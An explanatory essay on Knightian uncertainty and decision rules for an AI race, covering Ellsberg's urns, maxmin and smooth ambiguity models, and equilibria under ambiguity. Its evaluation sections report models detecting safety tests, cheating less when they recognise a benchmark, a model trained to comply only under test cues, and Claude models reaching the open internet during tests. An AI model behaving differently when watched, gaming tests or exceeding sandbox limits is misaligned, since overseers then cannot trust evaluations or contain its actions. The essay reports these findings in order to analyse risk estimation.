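# Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty about AI risk in strategic interaction

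## What does it mean for the risk of losing control of AI to be unknowable?

Ambiguity, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty in which a decision-maker cannot settle on one trustworthy probability. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. It differs from ordinary dislike of risk, since someone may bet on a fair coin and still refuse the same bet on a coin of unknown bias.

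Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty both bear on the competition to build advanced AI. The competing states and firms face a possible loss of control, in which an advanced AI acts beyond human direction with catastrophic effects for all of them, whoever built it. If one rival races while another pauses, the first may think the danger is smaller or may accept more risk. But two rivals with the same evidence and the same tolerance for risk can still choose differently if neither trusts any estimate of the danger, since they may react differently to that lack of trust. Whether the reaction tends toward restraint or racing matters only if the probability really is unknowable in a sense that affects decisions.

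### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for the remaining cases, where nobody has the frequencies, calculation is impossible, the event is in some way unique, or an important decision comes only once. Loss of control of an advanced AI fits all of these descriptions. There are no past cases to count, and a catastrophe on that scale might leave no chance to try again.

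Many economists doubted that the distinction made any difference to behavior. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 proposed inferring people's probabilities from their bets. If someone would rather bet on event A than on event B for the same $100 prize, they consider A more likely. If all their bets follow a few consistency rules, an observer can work out the probability they assign to each event, even when there are no statistics on it. One of Savage's rules, the sure-thing principle, holds that a choice between two bets should not depend on an outcome in which both pay the same.

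Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes bets on which reasonable people break these rules. In the simpler case, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio the player does not know, and another holds exactly 50 of each. Most people he asked did not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whether the prize was on red or on black. Someone with both preferences acts as if red and black each had less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances have to add up to one.

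His second case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The player compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose I over II and IV over III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colors, choosing I over II means r > b, while choosing IV over III means b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both. This contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize and however much people dislike risk, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs. Both popular choices have a known chance of winning, exactly 1/3 for bet I and exactly 2/3 for bet IV, while the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for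 II and from 1/3 to 1 for III.

Ellsberg acknowledged that he had gathered these answers informally. The answers were persuasive because of what people did after he showed them the contradiction. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to the rules. Several others, including Savage, thought it over and kept their original choices.

According to Ellsberg, the two sorts of bet differ in what he called ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the player's information about the odds. Ambiguity can be high even when the player has plenty of information, if that information conflicts.

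### Why the odds of losing control look ambiguous

Let p be the probability of loss of control if someone races to build advanced AI. Ellsberg's signs of high ambiguity include scanty, unreliable or conflicting evidence and expectations that differ widely from person to person, all of which are present for p.

The spread of opinion is the easiest to document. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an economic model of how to regulate a technology of unknown danger, reports results from two earlier studies. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, roughly half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. In a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, the 75th percentile of the estimates of AI's extreme risks was about 100 times the 25th. Neither result is an estimate of p, since some extremely bad outcomes would not result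 from loss of control.

A hundredfold gap could run, for example, from 0.1% to 10%, and half of the respondents would still lie outside it. A government that wants a single number has to choose a pooling method first, and the choice changes the answer fivefold in this example, since the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which averages ratios, is 1%. Forecasters can disagree without facing ambiguity, because each may trust her own number. The minister or chief executive who reads all the forecasts and cannot tell whose judgment to rely on does face ambiguity.

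In safety tests, developers and government institutes put new models into staged situations where misbehavior is possible and count how often it occurs. These tests may narrow the range less than one might expect, because recent models can often distinguish them from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models sort records of conversations and agent tasks into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

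In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

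The resulting error can run in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it, so a test that the model recognized would make it look much more honest than it is. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%, and peralice calls the whole exercise tentative. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and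 incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Evaluators have become wary of their own results. UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research from two Claude models, but could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested affected the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model remarked so often on being in a test that the results were unreliable.

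More tests of the same kind may not resolve this uncertainty. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats it as a problem of statistical identification. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model behaves well everywhere, and another is that it behaves well only when something in its input correlates with a test. If both imply the same distribution of results in every test the evaluator can run, no rule based on those results can separate them. Under Bayes' rule, the results also leave p unchanged, because evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and here that ratio is one. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 99 on the second hypothesis and one who began with even odds will both still hold their original odds after a thousand clean tests. In Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, each ball drawn gives the player some evidence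 about the mixture.

The result holds only if the model can detect signs of a test and the evaluator sees only its behavior. Examining the internal workings of models might distinguish those that behave the same way under testing. Santos-Grueiro also acknowledges that tests do reveal failures, but showed that the kind of model the argument requires is possible by training a small one, a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complied when there were explicit signs of a test and diverged without them.

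### The case for a rough number

A follower of Ramsey and Savage would say that all this makes p hard to estimate, but that p still has a value. People have to act anyway. Suppose a firm gains 1 from winning safely, loses 9 if control fails and gets 0 from a pause. Its expected gain from racing is (1 − p) − 9p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. If the firm races, it has acted as though p were below 10%, even if its executives call the risk unknowable. Kenneth Arrow complained in 1951 that Knight's uncertainties had "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities." Knight himself thought that a man facing an urn of unknown mixture would have to bet as if the colors were equally likely, in which case the distinction between risk and uncertainty would not affect what he does. Ellsberg's method offers a reply, because it tests several choices together. Some probability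 will always fit a single choice, but a pattern of choices, such as the two urn bets, can show that no probability fits them all.

There is also some evidence for estimating p. After Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Developers can therefore count small failures, but estimating p from that count also requires an assumption about how often a small failure would grow into a catastrophic one, and the transcripts contain no example of that happening.

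Not everyone agrees that test awareness makes the tests unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. That would make test results more trustworthy than they look. But the finding may not hold for long. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 is apparently the first model whose cheating changes when someone tells it about the test.

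*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for producing the missing numbers. Teams would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters would assign each a probability and a loss estimate, and the cycle would repeat. The precedent is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb scattering radioactive cesium over Atlanta. That precedent supports only the loss estimates. The insurers were told to assume the bombing, so they did not have to estimate its probability, which is the number nobody trusts for AI. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that the approach cannot eliminate deep ambiguity.

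Ellsberg supposed, for the sake of argument, that people can always weigh the candidate probabilities and arrive at a best guess. They can then ask how much to trust that guess. A minister may put the probability p of losing control of AI at 5% and still act differently than she would on a 5% chance at a roulette wheel. So p is unknowable in the sense that she can estimate it but may not rely on the estimate as she would on known odds. The formal decision rules for ambiguity turn a judgment about how far to trust the estimate into action.

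### Outcomes nobody has listed

All of this still assumes that people can say what might happen. Ellsberg's player knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI is a harder case, because analysts cannot list the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate. They contrast AI with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors do not know how often the drug will do so, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how much harm it does. Some of the catastrophes that frontier AI could cause have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. Writing scenarios helps people imagine some of these.

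Standard models of ambiguity leave out outcomes that nobody has imagined, because they assume a complete list of outcomes and treat only the probabilities as unknown. A modeller can avoid this problem by treating loss of control as a single outcome. But that outcome covers very different disasters, so the modeller has to guess how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is. The calculation also omits catastrophes that do not involve loss of control.

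### Doubt about the technology and doubt about the rival

Ellsberg gives the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as examples of matters likely to seem ambiguous. An AI race involves both ambiguity about the technology, which is doubt about the probability p that an advanced AI escapes its developer's control, and ambiguity about the rival, which is doubt about what the other player will do, such as whether a competing laboratory would keep to a pause.

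Doubt about p, the risk of losing control, affects a decision differently from doubt about the rival. The race can be drawn as a table, with a player's own actions, race or pause, as the rows and the rival's as the columns. Doubt about p makes the value of every cell in which somebody races uncertain, including the one where only the rival does. Doubt about the rival leaves the values unchanged but makes it uncertain which column will apply. A player who focuses on the worst value of p therefore has a reason to fear racing, while one who focuses on the rival's worst conduct may have a reason to fear pausing alone. Better tests would help with doubt about p, and inspections or intelligence would help with doubt about the rival.

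Real worries can combine doubt about the technology with doubt about the rival. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the finding came from the lab Neo Research and covered several models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An official in Washington who is unsure whether those systems are safe has a doubt about the technology, even though someone else controls it. Whether their developers would press ahead regardless is a doubt about the rival. The rival's conduct also depends on its own estimate of p, and when expert estimates differ by a factor of 100, a government can hardly be sure which one the rival believes.

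How much each doubt matters depends on the game the players are in. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Three simple games differ in how each player ranks four situations: racing alone, pausing together, racing together and pausing alone.

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** racing alone > pausing together > racing together > pausing alone. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is a race that both players like less than a joint pause.
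- **Stag hunt:** pausing together > racing alone > racing together > pausing alone. A joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, and each player wants to pause only if sufficiently confident that the other will.
- **Chicken:** racing alone > pausing together > pausing alone > racing together. Unless the players randomize, one races and the other gives way in equilibrium, and each would like to be the one who races.

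The value of p helps determine which ranking applies. A joint pause avoids the danger and racing alone does not, so racing alone becomes less attractive relative to a joint pause as p rises. If a player comes to rank racing alone below a joint pause, and the rest of the order is unchanged, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. A player who trusts no value of p may therefore not know which of the two games it is playing.

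## How do ambiguity-averse players decide?

An example with one player and no rival can show how the decision rules differ. She has the same payoffs as the firm in the earlier example (1 for winning safely, −9 for losing control, 0 for pausing), so racing is worth 1 − 10p and beats pausing only when p is below 10%. These payoffs are utilities, so they already reflect how much risk she is willing to take.

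The player has two estimates of p, 0.01 and 0.15, and no good reason to trust one over the other. Racing is worth +0.9 if p is 0.01 and −0.5 if p is 0.15. An ambiguity-neutral player with equal faith in both estimates averages them to 0.08, which makes racing worth +0.2, so she races. She would do the same if 8% were a frequency from thousands of past cases. An ambiguity-averse player might treat the two cases differently, and economists have proposed several rules for how she decides.

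Most of these rules relax the independence axiom of expected utility. The survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) states the axiom for players who can mix two actions, as if a coin toss with known odds decided which one pays out. Under the axiom, someone who prefers action f to action g also prefers a mixture of f with any third action h to the same mixture of g with h.

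The independence axiom rules out a preference for hedging. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, a bet on red and a bet on black look equally poor, but a player who lets a fair coin choose the color wins with probability exactly one half, whatever the urn holds. If she dislikes ambiguity, she has a reason to prefer this mixture to either bet, but the axiom requires her to be indifferent.

### Maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, made room for hedging and kept most of the rest. Their player holds a set C of priors instead of a single one, and she values an action f at

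V(f) = the minimum, over all priors π in C, of E_π[u(f)],

where u is her utility function and E_π is the expectation under prior π. She then takes the action with the highest V. In the example, racing has a minimum of −0.5 and pausing gives 0 under either estimate, so she pauses. Strictly, C also contains every average of its members, which here means every p from 0.01 to 0.15. That changes nothing, because the value of racing falls steadily as p rises and is lowest at 0.15.

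Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty-independence, which requires the preference between f and g to survive mixing with h only when h is constant, paying the same in every state of the world. Mixing in a constant provides no hedge, so it gives the player no reason to change her preference. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which says that if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either. Together with standard axioms such as transitivity and continuity, these two axioms are equivalent to the formula. A player who satisfies them all chooses as if she had a utility function and a set of priors and judged each action by its minimum expected utility over that set. Her choices determine the set uniquely unless she is indifferent among all actions.

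The rule predates the axioms. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald recommended that an experimenter without a prior choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest, which amounts to the same thing. The rule differs from minimax regret, a criterion Savage suggested, in which the player compares each action with the best she could have done. The greatest regret from racing is 0.5, if p is 0.15, and the greatest regret from pausing is 0.9, if p is 0.01. A player who minimizes her greatest regret would therefore race.

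A maxmin player values each action at its expected utility under the worst probability she takes seriously, which is different from assuming that the worst outcome will happen. She values racing at −0.5, not at the −9 she would get if control failed. If her estimates of the probability of failure ran from 0.01 to 0.05, she would race, since racing would be worth at least +0.5. Her choice depends on whether any of her estimates exceeds 10%.

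The set of priors often comes from disagreement among sources. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the same medical details for an imaginary couple into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The man's ten-year risk ranged from 25% to 53% and the woman's from 11% to 27%, even though the field has a great many past cases to learn from. A minister collecting forecasts of loss of control would get a far wider spread and would have to decide which forecasts to admit. The theorem doesn't specify how to choose them, and a maxmin player attaches no weights to the priors in her set. So if she admits one more forecaster, who puts p at 40%, the value of racing drops from −0.5 to −3, however little she trusts him.

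### Rules that also count the best case

Some people seek ambiguity out. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, kept Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms and dropped uncertainty aversion, so that a player may like hedging or dislike it. Such a player values an action somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility, and the balance may vary from one action to another. If the balance is the same for all actions, the result is alpha-maxmin:

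V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C).

The number α measures pessimism and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is maxmin. In the example, racing is worth 0.9 − 1.4α to the player, so she races if α is below about 0.64. At α = 0.5 she values racing at +0.2, the same as the neutral player, but only because the neutral player gives the two estimates equal weight.

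Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, start instead from a player who does have a best guess and only partly trusts it. Under their neo-additive rule she mixes the expected utility from her guess with the worst and best payoffs that could occur:

V(f) = (1 − δ) × E_π[u(f)] + δ × [α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)].

Here π is the decision-maker's best guess and δ is the degree of ambiguity, which is 0 if she trusts the guess completely. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (*Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, 2008) apply the rule to games, where π is a player's forecast of what her opponent will do. They call the share of δ that goes to the best payoff the player's degree of optimism.

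The worst payoff in this formula is the catastrophe. If the player's best guess is p = 0.08 and she puts all her distrust on the worst case (α = 1), racing is worth 0.2(1 − δ) − 9δ, and she pauses once δ exceeds about 2.2%. If she instead divides her distrust evenly between the best and worst payoffs, she still pauses when δ is 5%.

Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the rule is also a case of alpha-maxmin in which the set of priors contains every distribution that gives each state at least (1 − δ) times its probability under the best guess. With a guess of 8% and a distrust δ of 5%, p ranges from 7.6% to 12.6%. The range extends 4.6 points above the guess but only 0.4 below it, because there is far more room above 8% than below it. A pessimist who follows this rule will therefore react strongly to a little doubt about the probability of any rare disaster, and more strongly the worse the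 disaster is.

The neo-additive rule belongs to Choquet expected utility, a family of rules that Schmeidler introduced in the 1980s, in which the weights a player puts on events need not add up to one. For the full pessimist with a δ of 5%, a bet on safety has a weight of 0.874 and a bet on loss of control has a weight of 0.076, which add up to 0.95. Schmeidler's players obey independence only among actions that never rank two states in opposite orders, since such actions cannot hedge one another. Neo-additive players obey it more widely, among all actions that share a best state and a worst state. Eichberger and colleagues point out that general weights on n outcomes can take 2^n numbers to describe, whereas the neo-additive rule needs n + 1.

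The best and worst payoffs both get extra weight, so the same person can be too hopeful and too fearful at once. Chateauneuf and colleagues use this to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A laboratory could likewise overrate both the prize for winning an AI race and the chance of disaster, and which effect is larger would depend on the sizes of the payoffs.

### Smooth ambiguity

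A maxmin player ignores every prior except the one that makes an action look worst. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule under which all the priors count and the bad ones count for more. The player calculates the expected utility of an action under each prior, passes each result through an increasing function φ, and averages the transformed values using weights μ that reflect how plausible she finds each prior:

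V(f) = the sum, over priors π, of μ(π) × φ(E_π[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility with the average prior. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, the player is ambiguity-averse, because a shortfall under one prior hurts more than an equal gain under another helps. If φ is convex, the player is ambiguity-seeking.

A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means stronger aversion. With equal weights on the two estimates of p, the value of racing is −½exp(−0.9a) − ½exp(0.5a), and the value of pausing is φ(0) = −1. At a = 0.5, racing is worth −0.961, which is above −1, so the player races. At a = 1, it is worth −1.028, so she pauses. She switches from racing to pausing at about a = 0.86.

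These numbers are easier to compare after converting each one back into the sure payoff that the player would find equally good:

| Rule | Racing is as good as a sure payoff of | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | +0.20 | Race |
| Smooth, a = 0.5 | +0.08 | Race |
| Smooth, a = 1 | −0.03 | Pause |
| Smooth, a = 5 | −0.36 | Pause |
| Maxmin | −0.50 | Pause |

As a grows without limit, the smooth player's choices approach those of a maxmin player whose set contains the same priors.

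Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from assumptions about two kinds of bet. One is a lottery with known odds. The other pays according to which prior is right or, in a more practical version, which of several experts is the best informed. They assume the player maximizes expected utility in both but may be more cautious in the second. She may put a 20% chance on a given expert being the best informed, yet trust that number much less than a 20% chance in a lottery. A third axiom connects the two kinds of bet by having her treat any action as a bet on the priors that pays, under each prior, what the action would be worth to her if she knew that prior was correct. Her extra caution then appears as the curvature of φ.

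An ambiguity-averse player violates Savage's sure-thing principle, but only where she is unsure which prior is right. She also doesn't treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. For example, she treats an even chance of p being 1% or 15% differently from a known 8%, although the overall probability is the same.

Observers seldom see anyone bet on which prior is right, so Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the smooth rule from choices among ordinary actions alone. They focused especially on the case where the player believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief fits an urn better than it fits p, since Santos-Grueiro's argument implies that behavioral tests may never determine p.

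Every rule here also takes the list of candidate priors as given. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes ambiguity, defined as not knowing how much weight to give each model, from misspecification, where the models themselves may be wrong in unknown ways. If the true p is 40%, a player who carefully weighs 1% against 15% has handled the ambiguity well but still has the wrong answer. Hansen and Sargent have the player also consider distortions of each model, with a penalty that grows with the distortion.

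### How much ambiguity, and how much dislike of it

In the smooth model, u describes a player's attitude to risk, μ her information about the priors, and φ her attitude to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the ambiguity aversion of two players only if they share the same u and μ, and prove that one is more ambiguity-averse exactly when her φ is a concave transformation of the other's. An economist can therefore change φ without changing μ. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019) use this in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* to study how a game changes when its players become ambiguity-averse without learning anything new.

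Maxmin does not separate a player's evidence from her attitude to ambiguity in the same way. Suppose one maxmin player uses the range from 1% to 15% and pauses, while another uses 1% to 9% and races, since racing is worth at least +0.1 to her. The second player may have better evidence, or she may have the same evidence and leave out the extreme estimates because they bother her less. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set of priors mixes evidence with attitude. Reading the set as pure information avoids this, but then every player in the model has the same, most extreme attitude. Ghirardato and colleagues accept that reading. They recover the set from the comparisons in which a player never hedges, take it as the ambiguity she perceives, and conclude that maxmin is the most averse attitude possible for a given set.

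This separation matters for rivals in an AI race because they can share the same beliefs and tolerance for risk and still choose differently. Take two states with the same payoffs, the same two estimates of p and the same equal weights. State A has a = 0.5 and races, while State B has a = 1 and pauses. Neither is better informed. They agree that the average estimate is 8%, and either would race if both knew that 8% was the true figure. Their choices differ because A is less troubled by not knowing which estimate to believe. The more familiar explanations, that A thinks the danger is smaller or accepts more risk, don't apply here.

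A third state, C, has the same utility function as B and the same a of 1, but its experts differ less, with estimates of 7% and 9%, which again average 8%. Racing is worth +0.3 under the first estimate and +0.1 under the second, so C races, as would a maxmin player in its place. B and C differ in how much ambiguity they perceive, so exchanging evidence could bring their views closer, whereas A and B have no evidence to exchange.

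If B and C compared notes, both might race rather than both pause. B starts to race after its estimates narrow only slightly, to about 1.5% and 14.5%. A maxmin state with estimates evenly spaced around 8% would keep pausing until the upper one fell below 10%. In both cases the average estimate stays the same. Research that makes p better known can thus remove a reason for restraint without showing that AI is safer than people had thought.

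An ambiguity-averse player pauses in this example because pausing yields 0 whatever p is. In general, such a player favors the action whose value depends least on what is uncertain. Pausing loses some of this advantage when its own outcome is uncertain, for example because it depends on what a rival will do in the meantime.

### Telling ambiguity aversion from gloom and from risk aversion

An observer cannot tell from a pause alone why a state paused. The state may believe that p is 12%, which makes racing worth −0.2. It may accept 8% but count loss of control as −12 instead of −9, which makes racing worth 0.92 − 0.96, or −0.04. Or it may have the same payoffs, two estimates and dislike of ambiguity as B. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs to see the state make other choices.

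A player's risk aversion shows in what it chooses when the odds are known. If all three states learned for certain that p was 8%, the state that counts loss of control as −12 would still pause and the other two would race.

The observer can separate the remaining two by offering bets on both sides of an event, a method that Klibanoff and colleagues adapt from Ellsberg. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity loses control of AI, so the event must be less severe, such as a serious but survivable containment failure at a particular laboratory within a year. Suppose the states hold the same views about this event as about p. The observer first offers them a choice between a prize if the failure happens and the same prize on a wheel with an 8% chance of winning. The observer then offers a choice between the prize if the failure does not happen and the same prize on a wheel with a 92% chance.

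| Why the state paused | If p is known to be 8% | Failure, or the 8% wheel? | No failure, or the 92% wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomier belief (12%) | Races | Failure | Wheel |
| More risk aversion (−12) | Pauses | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Ambiguity aversion | Races | Wheel | Wheel |

The gloomy state prefers to bet on the failure because it thinks the chance of failure is higher than 8%. The ambiguity-averse state prefers the wheel both times. Risk aversion doesn't affect these choices because every bet offers either the same prize or nothing.

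Ghirardato and colleagues describe a survey in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians in Berkeley what they would pay for pairs of opposite bets on the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul, each with a $100 prize. On average, people offered about $41 for the San Francisco bets and $25 for the Istanbul ones. A belief that Istanbul is hot would raise the price of one Istanbul bet and lower the price of its opposite, so it poorly explains low prices on both.

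The test can miss ambiguity aversion if the prizes are small. Suppose the observer asks what chance on the wheel would make a player indifferent to each bet, and adds the two answers. A neutral player's answers add up to 100%. A maxmin player with the range from 1% to 15% says 1% and 85%, a total of 86%, however large the prize. State B's answers add up to about 99.5% when the prize is worth as much as winning the AI race, and closer to 100% when the prize is smaller. With an exponential φ, a state that dislikes ambiguity enough to give up the race could therefore look neutral in any bet a researcher can afford to offer.

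Ambiguity aversion may be even harder to detect from a state's choices within the race itself. Nearly every action there leaves the state worse off the higher p is. This is true even of partial insurance against loss of control, as long as the state would still rather keep control. The worst prior for all these actions is therefore the highest p, so a maxmin state with a range from 1% to 15% makes exactly the same choices as an ambiguity-neutral state that is sure p is 15%. An observer can't tell the two states apart from such choices, however many they record.

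Scaling the payoffs can distinguish a smooth player from an expected-utility maximizer or a maxmin player. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the race takes effect at all, so that racing is worth +0.45 or −0.25 instead of +0.9 or −0.5. An expected-utility maximizer makes the same choice as before, whatever her belief, because halving every payoff does not change which action is better. A maxmin player also chooses as before, as certainty-independence requires. State B, the smooth player, switches to racing, because halving the payoffs has the same effect as halving its ambiguity aversion, a.

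Hansen and Sargent's work helps explain why the smooth player so often resembles a pessimistic one. With an exponential φ, her rule is equivalent to imagining an opponent who shifts weight toward the bad estimates and incurs a penalty for each departure from her own weights. The larger a is, the smaller the penalty. For State B, the imagined opponent moves the weights from 50–50 to about 20–80, which raises the average p to 12%, and a neutral player who believed those weights would pause too. The smooth player doesn't always act as if she believed the shifted weights, however. For State A, the opponent raises the average to 10.4%, at which a neutral player would pause, but A races because the penalty is added to the value of racing.

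Even a clear pattern of hedging can be misleading evidence of ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues attribute every violation of the independence axiom to ambiguity, but they acknowledge that people also violate it in experiments with known odds, so their method finds too much ambiguity. It can also find too little, because a player who notices ambiguity and disregards it behaves like one who sees none. Nehring (2016) raises a more basic problem, using maxmin as his example. A representation theorem restates a pattern of behavior compactly, and we cannot formally infer a motive from behavior alone. A government that always acts on its worst estimate may distrust its forecasters, or it may expect the public to forgive excess caution more readily than a disaster.

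## What is an equilibrium between players who distrust their own forecasts?

The player in the earlier examples had no rival. When there is a rival, the value of racing or pausing also depends on what the rival does, so the player has to forecast it. In a Nash equilibrium, both players' forecasts are correct and both rely on them completely. If State A knows that State B will pause, or even that B will race with a probability of exactly 30%, B's conduct is not ambiguous to A. As Hanany and colleagues point out, a model with ambiguity about the rival's strategy therefore has to drop the assumption that each player responds to the rival's actual strategy.

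Players may have good reason to trust their forecasts less than this, because the rival may misunderstand the game or behave irrationally. *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium* points out that expected utility theory would still require a rational player to hold one specific belief about what an irrational opponent will do. The paper instead treats such an opponent as a source of genuine uncertainty and derives the player's best action from her attitude to that uncertainty.

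### Doubt about the rival's action

Eichberger and colleagues use the example of a firm considering entering a monopolist's market. Suppose each firm earns 1 if the monopolist accommodates the newcomer and loses 3 if the monopolist starts a price war, while the newcomer gets 0 by staying out. The newcomer forecasts accommodation but is a pessimist with a degree of distrust δ, so it values entering at (1 − δ) − 3δ and stays out once δ exceeds 25%. Its forecast is correct, because a monopolist with even a slight doubt that the newcomer will stay out does better by planning to accommodate. But staying out while the monopolist plans to accommodate is not a Nash equilibrium, since a newcomer who was sure of accommodation would enter.

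Whether the outcome is an equilibrium in some wider sense depends on how one defines what a player believes about her rival. The newcomer's priors put the chance of a price war anywhere from 0 to δ. In 1994, Dow and Werlang proposed an equilibrium for such players in which the actions a player believes in must be best responses for the rival. In a case like this one, their definition of belief covers only the actions to which every prior gives some chance. Only accommodation qualifies, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The newcomer can worry about a price war even though starting one would not be a sensible choice for the monopolist.

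Lo's 1996 definition also requires an action to be a best response if only some of the priors give it a positive probability. A price war would then have to be a best response too, which it is not, so the outcome fails. Eichberger and colleagues note that Lo's equilibria nearly always coincide with Nash equilibria, because his players never doubt that the rival will respond optimally. Klibanoff, also in 1996, let players choose mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. He required only that a player's set of priors include the strategy the rival actually uses. The newcomer's set includes a prior under which the rival is certain to accommodate, so the outcome meets Klibanoff's requirement.

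Eichberger and Kelsey's equilibrium under ambiguity builds on Dow and Werlang's and makes room for optimists. In the simple version by Eichberger and colleagues, each player i has a best guess π_i about the rival's action, a degree of distrust δ_i and a degree of pessimism α_i, and values actions by the neo-additive rule. Let R_j be the set of actions that are best for the rival, j, given j's own guess, distrust and pessimism. The two guesses form an equilibrium under ambiguity if

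supp(π_i) ⊆ R_j, for each player i and rival j,

where supp(π_i) contains the actions to which π_i gives a positive probability. Each player thus expects the rival to choose something that really is best for the rival, and does not fully trust that expectation. The modeller sets δ and α in advance, while the guesses come out of the game. If both players have a δ of 0, the result is a Nash equilibrium. When each guess names a single action, one can find the equilibrium by replacing every payoff with its neo-additive value and looking for a Nash equilibrium of the new game.

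In *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) extend the idea to all games with finitely many actions. They fix the size and shape of each player's set of priors and let its position adjust to what the rival does. They prove that an equilibrium then exists for any mixture of optimism and pessimism, as long as at least one action is possible under every prior in a set.

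In their example, two people want to meet but cannot communicate. Meeting at the cinema is worth 2 to each, and meeting at a restaurant is worth 1. Someone who goes out and finds nobody loses 4 at the cinema and 1 at the restaurant, and staying home is worth 0. Without ambiguity, there are three equilibria: both go to the cinema, both go to the restaurant, or both stay home. Suppose each expects the other to go to the cinema but allows up to a 50% chance that the other will go to the restaurant. Going to the cinema is then worth between −1 and 2, and a player who puts more than two thirds of the weight on the lower figure stays home. If players this cautious allow up to a 75% chance that their forecast is wrong, they won't go to the restaurant either, and the only equilibrium is for both to stay home.

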